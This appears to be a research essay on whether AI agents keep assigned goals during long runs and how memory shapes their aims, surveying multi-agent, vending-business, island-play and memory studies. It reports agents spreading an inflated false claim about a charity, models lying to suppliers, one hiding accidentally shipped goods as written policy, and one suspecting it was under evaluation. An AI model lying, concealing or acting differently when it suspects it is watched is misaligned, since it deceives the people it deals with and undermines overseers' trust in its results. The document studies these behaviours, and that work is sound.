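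Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes the Village after it had grown to 27 agents. They ran eight hours a day, mostly on assigned goals, although every few weeks they could choose their own. Kozobarich thinks the agents lack reliable signs that they have finished, so they invent some. While raising money for Doctors Without Borders, agents worried that people would not trust an appeal from AI, and they put more work into making their campaign verifiable than into reaching donors, although rules against contacting strangers also made outreach difficult. Other agents stopped too soon. Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly promised to make progress, then quit 80 minutes early and needed automatic reminders to start working again.

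Memory sometimes made matters worse. During the poverty project, agents offered the charity Heifer International a website for checking eligibility for benefits, and Heifer sent a polite and probably automatic rejection. The agents treated the reply as evidence that the site was useful, and wrote in memory that all future outreach had to mention it. They eventually told people that Heifer's teams used the site to check the eligibility of more than 100 million people. The agents kept the goal of reducing poverty throughout, but the false claim they used to pursue it grew as they passed it on.

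In another case, Gemini 3.1 made a note of which threads to avoid on a social network because the agents there were repeating themselves. When it later compressed its memory, the note became a warning that reading those threads could cause "context collapse within the simulation". The warning was a bad summary of a reasonable decision, but a human reading it would probably have thought that the agent had developed a strange fear.

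### Running a vending machine for a year

*Vending-Bench* gives an agent a clearer goal, to make money from a simulated vending machine. The agent has to find suppliers, order stock, set prices and pay a daily fee. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs of the original test, but every model had runs that went badly wrong (Petersson, 2025). Agents forgot orders, misread delivery schedules or got caught in loops of irrelevant messages, and they rarely recovered. These failures had no clear connection to when the context window filled up, so running out of room does not seem to have caused them.

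Andon Labs, the company behind the test, has since replaced it with a harder version, *Vending-Bench 2*. An agent starts with $500 and runs the business for a simulated year, which takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. The prompt states that only the agent's final bank balance counts. Suppliers may overcharge, deliver late or go out of business, and customers can demand refunds at any time. The agents have better tools for taking notes and setting reminders than in the original. The following averages are from Andon Labs and its update of September 24, 2026, *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench*.

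| Model | Average balance after one year (rounded) |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,500 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,400 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,200 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,500 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,200 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $5,400 |
| Grok 4.3 | $35 |

The best agents' behavior during the year is better evidence of whether goals survive than their balances are. Andon Labs found that these agents used their tools at a steady rate from beginning to end, with no sign of getting worse. But an agent can pursue profit all year and still be a mediocre negotiator, and these agents could have earned much more. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* reports Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy would make about $63,000, roughly four times GPT-6 Astra's result.

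Newer models do not always earn more. Opus 5.5 is one example, and Claude Fable 5.2, which ranked twelfth in November, is a more striking one. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report on Andon Labs' findings, says that Fable 5.2 suspected all year that it was being tested and recalled details from the paper about the benchmark. When a supplier went bankrupt, the model suspected a trap. It also placed orders too small for wholesale prices and bargained weakly. It was still running the business at the end, so its goal was stable in one sense, but it pursued that goal rather timidly. The report does not establish that suspicion caused the timidity.

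Menon and colleagues also saw some models in their trading tests remark that they might be under evaluation. Such suspicions make every simulated result harder to interpret, since an agent that keeps to its goal partly because it expects a grade may keep to it less reliably in a real shop.

Andon Labs has begun to test agents in real online shops. In its *Make Me a Million-Bench*, agents think of their own businesses and try to make a profit from actual customers. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* that Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each ran five businesses from November 30, with $1,000 per business. All 15 lost money. Astra made no sales but came first, with an average loss of $89, because it spent so little. Seventy-seven hours is too short to show whether the agents would have kept trying, and ranking them by profit over such a short period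 rewards doing almost nothing.

In the simulated business, some models pursued the goal steadily but dishonestly. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in its context or its reasoning showed that it had made the number up on purpose. By this standard, Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 all lied to suppliers. In one run, Opus 5.5 told a new supplier that it had paid its previous distributor about 21% less than it really had. GPT-6 Sol kept goods that nobody had charged it for. The prompt's statement that only the final balance counts may have encouraged this dishonesty, but GPT-6 Astra pursued the same goal without lying and earned the most.

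### Better models or longer runs

Menon and colleagues' first experiment gives the clearest evidence that newer models hold on to assigned goals better, because GPT-4o mini and its successors took the same test. The other comparisons are harder to interpret. The Village's later agents had different goals and worked longer hours than its first ones. Vending-Bench 2 introduced better notes, reminders and clearer scoring, so we can't attribute the lack of breakdowns among its best agents to newer models alone. Within Vending-Bench 2, the rise from Grok 4.3's $35 to Grok 4.7's roughly $10,500 reflects better models, but profit depends on skill at least as much as on keeping to a goal.

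There is little evidence that models lose their goals just because a run is long. At Apex Capital, drift no longer rose with the length of the run once the researchers had emptied the context. The best vending agents were as active at the end of the year as at the beginning. Dishonesty didn't always take long to appear either. Opus 5.5 gave a supplier false prices on day 200 of one run but on day 6 of another. However, a long run produces a long record, which can do harm if the record is bad. In the goal-switching test, most models that took over from GPT-4o mini drifted more when the first phase had lasted 32 quarters than when it had lasted 16.

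The effect of persistent memory is harder to isolate, because the Village and Vending-Bench agents all had some way of keeping notes. The Heifer and Gemini 3.1 cases show that notes can preserve and magnify an error, but not how often this happens or whether the same agents would have done better without them. The same difficulty arises with Grok 4.7, which hid duplicate shipments that suppliers had sent by accident and wrote in its notes that this was its policy. Running the same model without notes would show whether it needed the written policy to keep hiding shipments or would have made the same decision each time.

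## Whether agents without a task settle on lasting goals

Grok 4.7's policy of hiding duplicate shipments still served its assigned goal of making money. To find out whether agents come to pursue goals of their own, several research groups have given agents a memory and something to act on but no assigned goal, and told them to do what they like.

Many of these agents keep busy, but a habit, a project or a lasting goal could each explain that. A habit is something the agent repeats in similar circumstances. A project ends when the agent reaches a particular result, such as a complete list of flour prices. A lasting goal outlives any single project that serves it. If the bakery agent aimed to free the shop from its dependence on one mill, it might compile the price list, then approach a second mill, and abandon the list if it didn't help. AI safety researchers worry most about lasting goals,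 because an agent that has one can respond to a blocked project by starting another.

Powers's method of disturbing things helps to distinguish habits from goals, and one goal from another. Suppose the bakery agent updates the price list every morning without being told to, and one day somebody updates it first. An agent acting out of habit would probably go through the list anyway. If it only wanted a complete list, it would stop, and if it wanted the list in order to haggle, it would start haggling. Researchers who studied agents without a task did not run this test, but resets and accidents sometimes had a similar effect.

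### Thirty hours on an island

In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues gave 13 agents running on Claude Opus 4.7 a body on a simulated island. The island had flat-topped hills, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring, and the agents perceived it only as text. They could walk, jump, and pick up, place or throw things. Each run lasted 30 hours. At the end of every hour, the harness cleared the agent's context and reset the island, so only the agent's files carried over. Each session opened with the message "Begin", and whenever an agent stopped, it received an automatic message to continue doing whatever it wanted.

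The agents stacked towers, climbed hills, laid out pictures on the ground and tested the island's physics. One went bowling with the rock and used the ring as a basketball hoop. Eight of the 13 reached the top of the Spire, the island's highest point, the first in its second hour and the last in its thirtieth. Four built a column of at least ten cubes. All 13 started with the same model, files and island, so their differences presumably began with chance and grew as each agent built on its own notes.

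The researchers had an AI model search the transcripts for episodes of play. It found 682 in 23 runs, ten of them on other companies' models. About three quarters of the episodes (520) fell within a single hour, and the longest spanned 29 hours. The hourly resets probably shortened many episodes by destroying whatever the agent had built. Because the AI model was searching for play, it could also have missed a long, dull pursuit.

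The agents readily changed, dropped or reinterpreted goals they had set themselves, which was one sign of play. One agent planned a trail of stones leading to a mountain. After four versions of its script had failed and only two stones were in place, it put the ring at the other end and called the result a comet. Another agent was arranging eight stones in a circle and could not place the last one, so it called the gap a gate. An agent that can reinterpret a failure as a success has little reason to resist whatever blocked its original goal.

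Other goals were firmer. One agent spent five hours, with breaks, finding a way up the Spire. Another trapped itself inside a hexagon of six cubes it had built. It removed a cube to escape, then put the cube back and trapped itself again, and repeated this until it found a route that left the hexagon whole. A third decided to place an object on top of each of the island's eleven hills and kept a tally. It took up the same challenge in about a dozen later sessions, although each reset had cleared the hills and its context, so it must have got the idea from its files.

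One agent's program for juggling two cubes reported 50 cycles in 2.4 seconds, but a single throw takes about 2.6 seconds to go up and come down. The agent worked out that it had mostly been catching the cubes just after letting go. It withdrew the record, which an agent that cared only about the recorded number would have kept, and managed ten real cycles in 30.7 seconds.

In all these cases, the obstacle was the island's physics or the agent's own mistakes. Nobody tried to persuade an agent to drop a project, and the agents had no other tasks to do. The researchers later assigned them tasks, such as building towers of five cubes, and the experienced agents generally did better than newcomers. This suggests that they had not remained devoted to their own projects.

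### One figure per session

Agent 12 comes closest to having a lasting goal. In each of 25 consecutive sessions, it arranged the cubes and the ring into a figure on the ground. At the start of a session, it looked through its record of past figures and chose one that was missing. In its fifth hour, it had already made several clock faces, so it laid out the letter E instead of reusing its clock-face script. It then made an anchor, a butterfly and an hourglass, and in hour 29 it made a sailboat to go with the anchor.

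Each figure was a project with a clear end, but the whole series may be best described as a habit of doing projects. If agent 12 had wanted the anchor to exist, it would have rebuilt it after the next reset, but it always moved on to something else. It kept to a rule of making one new figure per session, even though it often got stuck among its own cubes and had to write a second or third script to finish. Apart from the occasional companion piece, the figures do not seem to have served any further purpose.

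The series depended on memory. Suppose the agent knew 40 shapes and picked one at random each session, with no record of the earlier ones. The chance that 25 picks would all be different is

(40 × 39 × … × 16) / 40²⁵ ≈ 0.00006,

or about 1 in 18,000. With a list, avoiding repeats is easy. The harness also made the list hard to overlook, because it put a one-line summary of every recorded event into the prompt at the start of each session.

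A mistaken note may also have narrowed the agent's choices. Agent 12 had marked as verified that jumping didn't help with climbing, and it advised its later selves not to waste time on the hills. That left drawing on flat ground as one of the main things to do. The researchers later removed particular notes from some agents' memories, but not agent 12's list, so it is unclear whether the drawing would have stopped without it.

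### How much the set-up supplied

The main runs included a file describing the agent's character, with lines such as "You are naturally curious. You get bored easily." That alone could explain why agent 12 kept looking for new shapes. The researchers ran five more agents without the file and with a system prompt that gave little more than the locations of the workspace and the island. The range of activities was not clearly different from that in the main runs.

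This is fairly good evidence that the agents did not explore merely because of the file's instruction to be curious. But there were only five runs, and the comparison covered which activities appeared, not how long agents stuck with them. These agents also still had memory files with instructions on what to record and still received the messages telling them to continue.

Changing the model made a much bigger difference. Five agents on GPT-5.5 and five on Kimi K2.6 had the full text about curiosity, yet they played far less than the Claude agents. Only one of the GPT agents recorded building a tower, and none of the Kimi agents recorded laying out a pattern. The AI model that searched for play found an average of 38 episodes per Claude agent, 22 per Kimi agent and 15 per GPT agent. This fits the deflationary view, although each company's model ran in that company's own coding software, which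 could account for part of the gap.

The Claude agents did not stay active without help either. They frequently ended their turn as if they had finished. When the researchers relied on compaction alone to manage the context, agents became less active after a few hours and often fell into loops of idling, so the researchers introduced the hourly resets. An agent with a strong goal of its own should not need a fresh start every hour to keep pursuing it. But the long context may have caused the idling. Resting agents sometimes answered each automatic message with a single full stop, and they may have kept doing so because they were copying their earlier replies, as other models copied their own wrong sums.

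### Ten cycles with nothing to do

Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, ran six models three times each, for ten cycles per run. The agents could save memories and write to a human operator, but could not act on anything else. The system prompt told each agent that it had no external task and could do what it wanted. It also described the agent as designed for continuous exploration and told it to choose proactively what to explore, so the agents had at least a general direction.

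In seven of the 18 runs, the agent gave itself a project. One agent, running on OpenAI's o3, chose ant colonies as its topic. It took a well-known search algorithm based on ant trails and thought of adding a chemical signal that repels ants. It wrote out the mathematics and a test program. Because it could not run code, it checked the program for bugs by reasoning. In four runs, agents experimented on themselves. A Gemini agent predicted what it would do first in the next cycle, got it wrong and designed a better experiment. The agents in the other seven runs mostly philosophised about their own nature.

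What the agents chose to do depended heavily on the model. All six runs of GPT-5 and o3 produced projects, and all three runs of Claude Opus 4.1 turned to philosophy, while Grok 4 did something different each time. The runs were separate, so shared memories cannot explain the similarities between runs of the same model. Szeider thinks the patterns probably reflect the models' training data and biases in their design.

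The o3 agent stayed on the subject of ants for all ten cycles. But each cycle included the full history of earlier messages, so the agent could simply continue what it had been writing, and nobody tried to divert it. The operator did question a connection that one Claude Opus agent had drawn to Gödel's theorems. That agent conceded that it had preferred an attractive link to a rigorous one, and changed its approach. No agent asked for more capabilities or tried to keep itself running after the session. An agent with an ambitious goal might well have done so, though ten cycles may be too few for such a goal to develop.

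*LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool, 2025) describes an agent whose harness required it to invent a task at the start of each run if the user had not given it one. At the end of each run, the agent stored a summary in a file. It used Qwen3-4B, a small model, and the prompt encouraged it to be curious. Without a user's task, it wrote a calculator, a password generator, a leap year checker and other programs that are common exercises in such models' training data.

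Sometimes the agent failed to record that it had done a task and set itself the same one in the next run, so it repeatedly wrote programs about leap years. The tasks became more varied when the researchers encouraged the agent to store each task with its action and outcome. Better memory reduced repetition, as it did for agent 12, and a repeated activity is weak evidence of a lasting goal unless the agent has a record of having done it before. When a user asked for more novel tasks, the agent adjusted its next choice but soon lost the advice because it never saved it.

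Many agents adopt no goal. In *Read and Ignore*, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) gave ten mostly small or older models access to the working files of invented public services, such as a hospital's staffing plans, which contained problems an agent could fix. In 1,800 runs, the prompt was "Do what you want." or something similarly open. In 80% of these runs, the agent wrote nothing before it ran out of turns or time. Agents spent most of their turns reading and rereading the files, and 19% of runs led to a file or a self-chosen task. In about a third of runs, the agent stated that it needed an instruction, though it had no way to ask for one.

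The models again differed greatly. Gemma-3-12B never produced anything, while Apertus-8B produced something in 90% of its runs, mostly boilerplate. Each run had at most 50 turns and no memory of earlier runs, so the study measures whether agents take up a goal, not whether they keep it. Newer models may also be less passive. When Kozachek and Srivastava told agents to look at the files and see what needed doing, Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked on one of the planted problems in 87% of runs, compared with 3% for the nine older or smaller models.

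### Free weeks in the AI Village

AI Digest's *Each agent* (2025) covers a week in December 2025 when the agents in the AI Village chose their own goals. An organiser asked every agent to pick something entirely new, and suggested clearing their inboxes as a side task. GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 spent the week on their inboxes, a goal that came more or less directly from the organiser's message. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 corresponded with people about philosophy, and DeepSeek-V3.2 built a dashboard of the Village's activity.

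Two Gemini agents began cataloguing supposed faults in their computers, which they called the "Atlas of Friction". The next day, the organiser explained that most of these faults were their own mistaken clicks and keystrokes. The agents gave up the catalogue, and one of them described it as a waste of time. This is only weak evidence that they lacked commitment, because a person who learned that a project rested on a misunderstanding would probably drop it too. Gemini 2.5 Pro was far more persistent in trying to get a single file, one version of a status board, from another agent. It tried e-mail, shared links and several download tools for two and a half days, until a colleague sent the file through the chat in 24 pieces. Judged by effort and resistance to setbacks, this was one of the most goal-directed episodes of the week.

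In February 2026, the agents had another free week. The organiser urged them to keep working on whatever they liked and not "to sleep, wait, or monitor", so their constant activity is weak evidence of any drive of their own. *Pick your own goal* (AI Digest, 2026) reports that many chose to document the Village itself. A handbook grew from 7 sections to more than 45 in a day. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which joined that week, began a series of essays about how agents work together and had reached number 52 by the day before the week ended. In that essay, it admitted that it was summing up a series it mostly hadn't read. The essays look like a habit, since each stood alone and the agent kept writing whether or not anyone was reading.

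The agents worked together on a timeline of the Village's history. They divided up the periods and expanded the timeline from 276 events to 487 in two days. When they discovered that most of the dates were unreliable, they worked out the correct ones from transcript headings and repaired the whole record. They were clearly working toward an accurate timeline, at least for that week.

Neither week could show whether an agent would keep a self-chosen goal after being given a new assignment. An agent returning to the timeline without being asked, in a week when the organisers had assigned something else, would be stronger evidence. Both accounts are also summaries by Claude Sonnet 4.5, and AI Digest warns that they may contain inaccuracies.

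### An agent that has to stay alive

A prompt can suggest goals even if it states that the agent has none. In *TerraLingua* (2026), a study of agents in a simulated world, the usual prompt told them that they had "no set goal" and then listed things they might do, including exploring, surviving, competing and fighting. The study also ran a version without this text, which is the better test of what agents do unprompted.

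*OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) did much more to shape what agents would pursue. The researchers ran six agents on the open internet for about twelve weeks without an assigned task. Each agent had a persistent memory and a fixed monthly budget that every model call reduced, and an agent that used up its budget counted as dead. The researchers built the agents on OpenClaw, but removed or reversed its default instructions against self-preservation and its default of keeping agents silent until someone addresses them. Background programs suggested what an agent could do next.

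Early on, one agent spent most of its daily budget on waking up every five minutes and going back to sleep. After the researchers lengthened the interval, it chose the name sami and rewrote its character file, centering it on a greeting to "the next self who wakes up". The agents also tried to earn money. When mass posting drew little response and platforms blocked their attempts to get paid, they wrote fewer, more distinctive pieces and put more effort into relationships.

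Of all these cases, the agents in OpenLife seem most clearly to have pursued projects as means to a further end, because for weeks they replaced projects that failed with others that served the same purpose. But that purpose was staying alive, and the harness renewed it each time it charged their budgets. People also set up accounts for the agents, repaired failures and changed the software during the experiment, often at the agents' request. Masumori and colleagues call the work a proof of concept and do not claim full autonomy. They could learn more about what sustains the goal by giving the same agents unlimited budgets and restoring the original instructions. If the agents still saved money and looked for income, their notes or their training would be sustaining the goal without the pressure that first produced it.

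## What changes when memory is added, removed or edited

Giving the OpenLife agents unlimited budgets would show whether the threat of running out of money kept them working. If they carried on, researchers would still have to change the agents' notes without changing the model to find out whether the notes or the training was responsible. This is much easier with an agent than with an animal. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026), which compares memory in brains and language models, points out that researchers can change one chosen component of a language model system and rerun it under controlled conditions.

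Memory can affect an agent in three ways. It can add an ability, as when the bakery agent looks up what it paid in March and haggles better. It can change the agent's choice of means, as when a note about unanswered e-mails leads it to phone the mill. Or it can change the agent's ends, so that it works towards a different outcome, such as keeping the mill in business. Only the last would be a new goal. Researchers often can't tell the three apart from a task score, because an agent that knows less and an agent that wants something else may both do badly.

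### Thirty hours of notes against none

In *Is this machine playing?*, 13 agents spent 30 hours on a simulated island with no assigned task. Each agent then got a goal and an hour in a fresh copy of the island. Thirteen newcomers, which ran on the same model but had only blank templates for memory files, got the same goals.

| Assigned goal | With 30 hours of notes | Without notes |
|---|---|---|
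| Build many towers of five cubes | 8 of 13 built more than two (at most 16) | 2 of 13 built more than two (at most 6) |
| Get objects onto the Spire, the highest point | 10.3 objects on average | 3.5 objects on average |
| Throw a cube onto the Spire from the ground, fast | 3 of 13 failed | More than half failed |
| Build the tallest single tower | About the same | About the same |

If the notes made no difference, a gap as wide as the one in the first row would arise by chance about one time in 25. Both groups used the same model weights, so whatever the experienced agents had learned must have been in their files.

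To find out which notes mattered, the researchers erased every mention of one technique from one agent's notes. The island starts with 12 cubes, enough for two towers of five, but throwing the rock hard enough produces more. The agent built six towers on average with this technique in its notes and two without it, while its scores on the other three goals did not change. This is the clearest case of memory supplying an ability, because the agent had the same instruction both times and, without the technique, still built as many towers as its starting cubes allowed.

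Notes can also make an agent worse at a task. Two of the experienced agents built towers only four cubes high, shorter than any newcomer's. Another weak builder had recorded that placing cubes was unreliable and that it should throw them into position instead. The note was false, and the agent built taller towers after the researchers erased it. It had been trying to build towers by a bad method, though its earlier results could have been mistaken for a loss of interest after 30 hours of self-directed play.

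The researchers chose three agents for these erasures and ran each version five times per goal. The repeated runs show that the effects were not flukes, but three histories are too few to show how often a note helps or harms. The experiment also could not easily have detected a change in what an agent was trying to achieve. An experienced agent's score would have dropped whether it held a false belief or neglected its assigned tower to draw another picture on the ground.

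### Better informed and sooner finished

In *PAST-Bench*, Xue, Ding and colleagues (2026) compared agents with and without access to material the agents had saved, using the same model, prompts and tools. The benchmark has 26 scenarios of several sessions each. In a typical one, an early session gives the agent a rule, a procedure or a correction, and a later task depends on it without restating it. Access to saved material raised the average score of each of seven models by 0.13 to 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-5.4, for instance, went from 0.51 to 0.75.

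An agent without access to the rule has to guess it, so some gain from memory is almost guaranteed. The variation between harnesses is more interesting. With one model, MiniMax-M2.7, four existing harnesses produced changes of +0.13, +0.13, +0.12 and −0.08. With the last harness, the agent did better when it could not use its memory.

In some scenarios, the agent's records already contain the answer but the agent has to think to check them, so its score depends on effort as well as information. Memory raised scores in these scenarios by only 0.05 to 0.11, which suggests that agents often didn't use an ability they had. When Xue and colleagues made the harness block any answer that depended on the past until the agent had checked its records, the gain for MiniMax-M2.7 rose from 0.09 to 0.17.

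The gap between runs with and without memory can be misleading, though. Across all the scenarios, the same blocking rule lowered the score with memory from 0.66 to 0.55, but the gap grew from 0.13 to 0.17 because the score without memory fell even further. Xue and colleagues call their comparison a strong control, not causal proof, since it switches all saved material on or off at once. They suggest deleting, replacing or corrupting single items in future work, much as the island researchers did.

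Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, tested memory in research work, where it might help most. Five agents, including ones running on Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, each worked through series of three to five related machine learning problems, usually with 30 minutes per problem. In one version, the agent kept its conversation, files and code between problems; in the other, it started afresh each time.

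Qin and colleagues measured both the final result and how early good results came. For the latter they averaged the best score so far over the whole time allowed, B:

U = (1/B) × ∫ (best score by time t) dt, from 0 to B.

Suppose two agents both end with a solution that scores 0.8, but one finds it after 5 minutes and the other after 15. With 30 minutes allowed, the first gets 0.8 × 25/30 ≈ 0.67 and the second gets 0.8 × 15/30 = 0.40. The first is 27 points ahead on a 100-point scale, although their final solutions are equally good.

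Keeping the earlier work improved this measure for all five agents, by 3.0 to 21.3 points. Final results changed by −0.9 to +7.6 points, and only Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained much. On average, the agents that kept their earlier work were 24 points ahead after a quarter of the time and 1.2 points ahead at the deadline.

Most of the advantage from drawing on earlier work came from a quicker or better start. When Qin and colleagues compared equal numbers of attempts and discounted the lead from the first working solution, no agent kept an advantage. Four of the five agents also produced fewer valid solutions when they could draw on earlier work, so there is no sign that continuity made them search harder, though they may have spent longer on each solution. The comparison was repeated three times for one agent, but the results for the others each come from a single pair of runs.

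Another part of the study removed the continuous session and let agents pass on only written summaries of their lessons. Some agents got their own lessons from related problems, some got lessons from an unrelated series, and some got none. For two of the models, the unrelated lessons improved the final results about as much as the relevant ones, so part of the benefit of notes may have little to do with their content. Perhaps reading careful lessons prompts the model to work carefully. Comparing notes with no notes would not reveal this, so experiments also need a condition with irrelevant notes.

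### Habits that leak into other tasks

One of the island agents had learned to throw a cube mid-jump, which sends the cube much higher. The designers did not know their simulator allowed this. When the researchers erased the agent's note about this technique, its time to land a cube on the Spire went from 60 seconds to 19 minutes. But when its goal was to get as many objects up there as possible, it did better without the note, probably because it went back to placing them by hand, which is slower but more reliable. In both tasks, erasing the note changed the agent's method but not its goal.

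Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, studied a more troubling change in how agents carry out a task. Their agents had to make a single tool call for a professional task, such as merging a large product catalogue. The researchers compared agents with no memory of the user, agents with neutral memories, and agents with memories that showed a trait such as impatience in the user's private life. In one case, agents often chose the "quick" check over the "comprehensive" one before a big merge when they remembered that the user habitually skimmed novels, which was no reason to prefer the quick check.

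For each task, Dabas and colleagues listed the settings that mattered and counted how many moved to a worse value than the agent had chosen without memory. If r is that share, then

drift = r (with trait memories) − r (with neutral memories).

The neutral memories, like the irrelevant lessons in the research study, show what happens when the prompt merely contains memories.

| Model | Settings made worse, neutral memories | Settings made worse, trait memories |
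|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5% | 83% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6% | 80% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8% | 72% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 12% | 70% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 8% | 66% |
| GPT-5.4 | 7% | 50% |
| GPT-5.2 | 6% | 41% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5% | 38% |

These figures show how bad the drift can get, not how common it is, because an AI model wrote the 105 scenarios and revised them repeatedly to produce as much drift as possible in GPT-5.2. The memories also tended to share words with the tool's settings. When Dabas and colleagues moved each set of memories to a different task with no words in common, Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 85% of its drift and GPT-5.4 kept 41%. The shared wording therefore increased the drift but did not cause all of it.

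A few such memories can have almost as much effect as many. In the scenarios about impatience, Gemini 3.1 Pro made 88% of the settings worse when a quarter of its memories showed the trait, and 89% when all of them did. GPT-5.4 responded more gradually. Telling it to ignore irrelevant memories reduced the share of worse settings from 50% to 33%, still far above the 7% with neutral memories.

The researchers also compared Llama 3.3 70B's internal activity when the prompt told it to be hasty with its activity when the prompt told it the opposite. This gave them a direction in the activity that corresponds to haste, and they found directions for the other traits in the same way. Memories of the user's private habits moved the activity in the same direction as the explicit instruction. When the researchers pushed it back, the model returned to the right setting in 49 of 66 cases. The memories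 seem to have worked as instructions, although they only stated facts about the user. The bakery agent's line about the mill could do the same, even if it only records a fact such as "the baker likes the people at the mill".

Tool drift is best classed as a change of means, since the agent still merged the catalogue, but the case is borderline. An agent that favours speed in every task, whatever the task needs, has something close to an extra aim. A single tool call can't show that an agent is pursuing speed, which would also require it to take extra steps to work faster, such as looking for faster tools, or to give up something else it had been told to achieve.

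### An agent that never used its memory

Having a memory and using it are different things, as Lenton, Arif and Mahmood (2026), in *Continual-ARC*, found with a series of 200 visual puzzles. The puzzles followed 25 hidden rules, and each rule came up eight times with new pictures. An agent could ask for worked examples, but each example and each wrong answer used up part of a budget. An agent that wrote down a rule the first time could save most of that cost later. To measure the saving, the researchers also ran each agent with its memory wiped before every puzzle:

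share saved = (cost when wiped − cost with memory) / cost when wiped.

One agent, running on OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna in a harness called prime-agent, never wrote anything to its persistent store in three runs totaling 600 sessions. By default, the harness saved notes to a temporary store that disappeared at the end of each session, and the agent had to set an option to keep them. The instructions explained this and stated that the rules would come up again. The agent with memory spent about as much on returning rules as the one whose memory the researchers had wiped, which is unsurprising because neither had notes from earlier sessions.

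A software fault may be part of the explanation. Several of the harness's add-on programs failed to load in these runs, including one that reviews a conversation and updates the store. The harness reported the failures to the agent at the start, and the automatic review never ran. But the agent could still save notes by other means. When Lenton and colleagues asked it after every puzzle to save anything useful, it wrote to its store in 52% to 83% of the puzzles, depending on how much reasoning they allowed. At the highest reasoning level, this cut the cost of a later test on the same rules by 42%. They also replayed some puzzles with the add-ons working and found no difference beyond chance, but they used two other models, GLM-5.3 Flash and Qwen3.5-9B, so GPT-6 Luna might still have behaved differently. The fault probably contributed less than the default setting and the agent's failure to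 think ahead.

GLM-5.3 Flash had the opposite problem in the same harness, saving plenty of notes but rarely being shown the right one. Without being specifically asked, it saved 106 notes covering all 25 rules. The harness showed it at most six per puzzle and chose them before the agent knew which rule was coming. It showed the right note in only 40 of the 154 cases where one existed. The agent used 10.6% of its budget in those 40 cases, compared with 23.7% in the other 114.

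With a second harness, hermes-agent, memory changed how GPT-6 Luna worked but did not make it measurably cheaper to run. The harness required the agent to load its saved advice, and at the lowest level of reasoning the agent then ran code 2.7 times per puzzle instead of 15.4. It did about equally well. This is another change of means, though an observer who counted only actions could easily mistake it for a loss of effort.

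When Lenton and colleagues gave the agents expert advice on what to save and how to reuse it, GPT-6 Luna saved 62% to 72% of the cost in all three harnesses they tried. The agents could benefit from memory, but they needed to be told how. This counts against the idea that an agent will form lasting goals as soon as it has somewhere to write them. An agent that doesn't record a rule it will obviously need again seems unlikely to record a goal of its own, at least with these models and harnesses.

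Notes helped little on puzzles with new rules, but training helped more. After Qwen3.5-9B was trained to imitate GLM-5.3 Flash's moves, it saved 29% of the cost on puzzles whose rules were not in its training, though part of that gain came from learning to operate the harness. Still, if memory stored in a model's weights transfers to new situations more readily than memory stored as text, the experiments on notes may understate what an agent with weight-based memory could carry over.

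### Why so little is known about ends

All the comparisons so far gave the agent a goal and measured how, or how well, the agent pursued it. None measured whether the agent's memory had changed which goal it pursued.

Claims about how memory affects goals are more common than tests of them. The survey *From Storage to Experience* (2026) claims that memory reduces goal drift by keeping high-level goals explicit. This is plausible, since agents tend to break a rule when a summary leaves it out and obey it again when someone restores it. But memory may also contain notes that draw the agent away from its assigned goal, so the net effect could be either less drift or more.

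*Layered Mutability* (2026) describes an experiment that changed two sentences in a model's description of itself, let 50 memories build up under the new description, and then restored the old one. The experiment measured how far the wording of the model's answers moved from the original, where 0 means identical. The new description alone moved it by 0.77 for GPT-4o mini and 0.73 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Adding the memories raised these figures to 0.83 and 0.75. Memory added little, though the new description had left little room for further change. The bigger limitation is that a model can word an answer quite differently and still have the same goal.

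The trading simulations in which one model took over another's history are better evidence about goals, because some models adopted the goal they found in the record over the one in their instructions. However, that record was a transcript in the context window, not a memory the agent had written itself. According to *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (2026), a goal that a misaligned model leaves in persistent memory can still affect behavior after ten unrelated sessions, although the effect fades somewhat in the more harmful scenarios. Hardly any experiments have tested whether an ordinary agent would write a goal into its memory and then pursue it to the detriment of its assigned one.

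### An experiment that could test ends

A suitable experiment could start with 20 copies of the bakery agent in 20 simulated bakeries, all with the same model, harness and instructions, and all with empty memory files. After three months of simulated work, researchers would read the files and look for aims that nobody assigned. For example, several agents might have written that they should stay on good terms with their first mill.

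The researchers would then copy each of these agents several times and edit the copies' files. One copy would keep its file unchanged. A second would lose the line about good terms but keep every fact about the mill, such as its prices and the discount it gave in March. Without those facts, the agent might perform worse, which could be mistaken for a change in its goals. A third would get an equally long line about something irrelevant, to control for the effect of having any note at all. The researchers would also log whether each agent opened its file, since an unread note can have no effect.

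Each copy then receives offers from a second mill that is equally good but cheaper by varying amounts. The measure is the price difference per bag at which the copy is equally likely to choose either mill. If the copy with its own file will pay an extra $2.00 and the copy without the line will pay an extra $0.20, the line accounts for $1.80 of the $2.00.

The relationship could still be a means of getting flour, so the baker announces that the shop will close on Saturday and needs one last delivery. Good relations with the mill are then no longer useful to the bakery. If the extra price falls to almost nothing, the agent valued the relationship for the sake of the flour. If it stays near $1.80, the agent may be pursuing the relationship for its own sake, or it may not have understood what the closure means. Researchers can check the second possibility by asking a separate copy of the agent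 whether the bakery will need the mill again.

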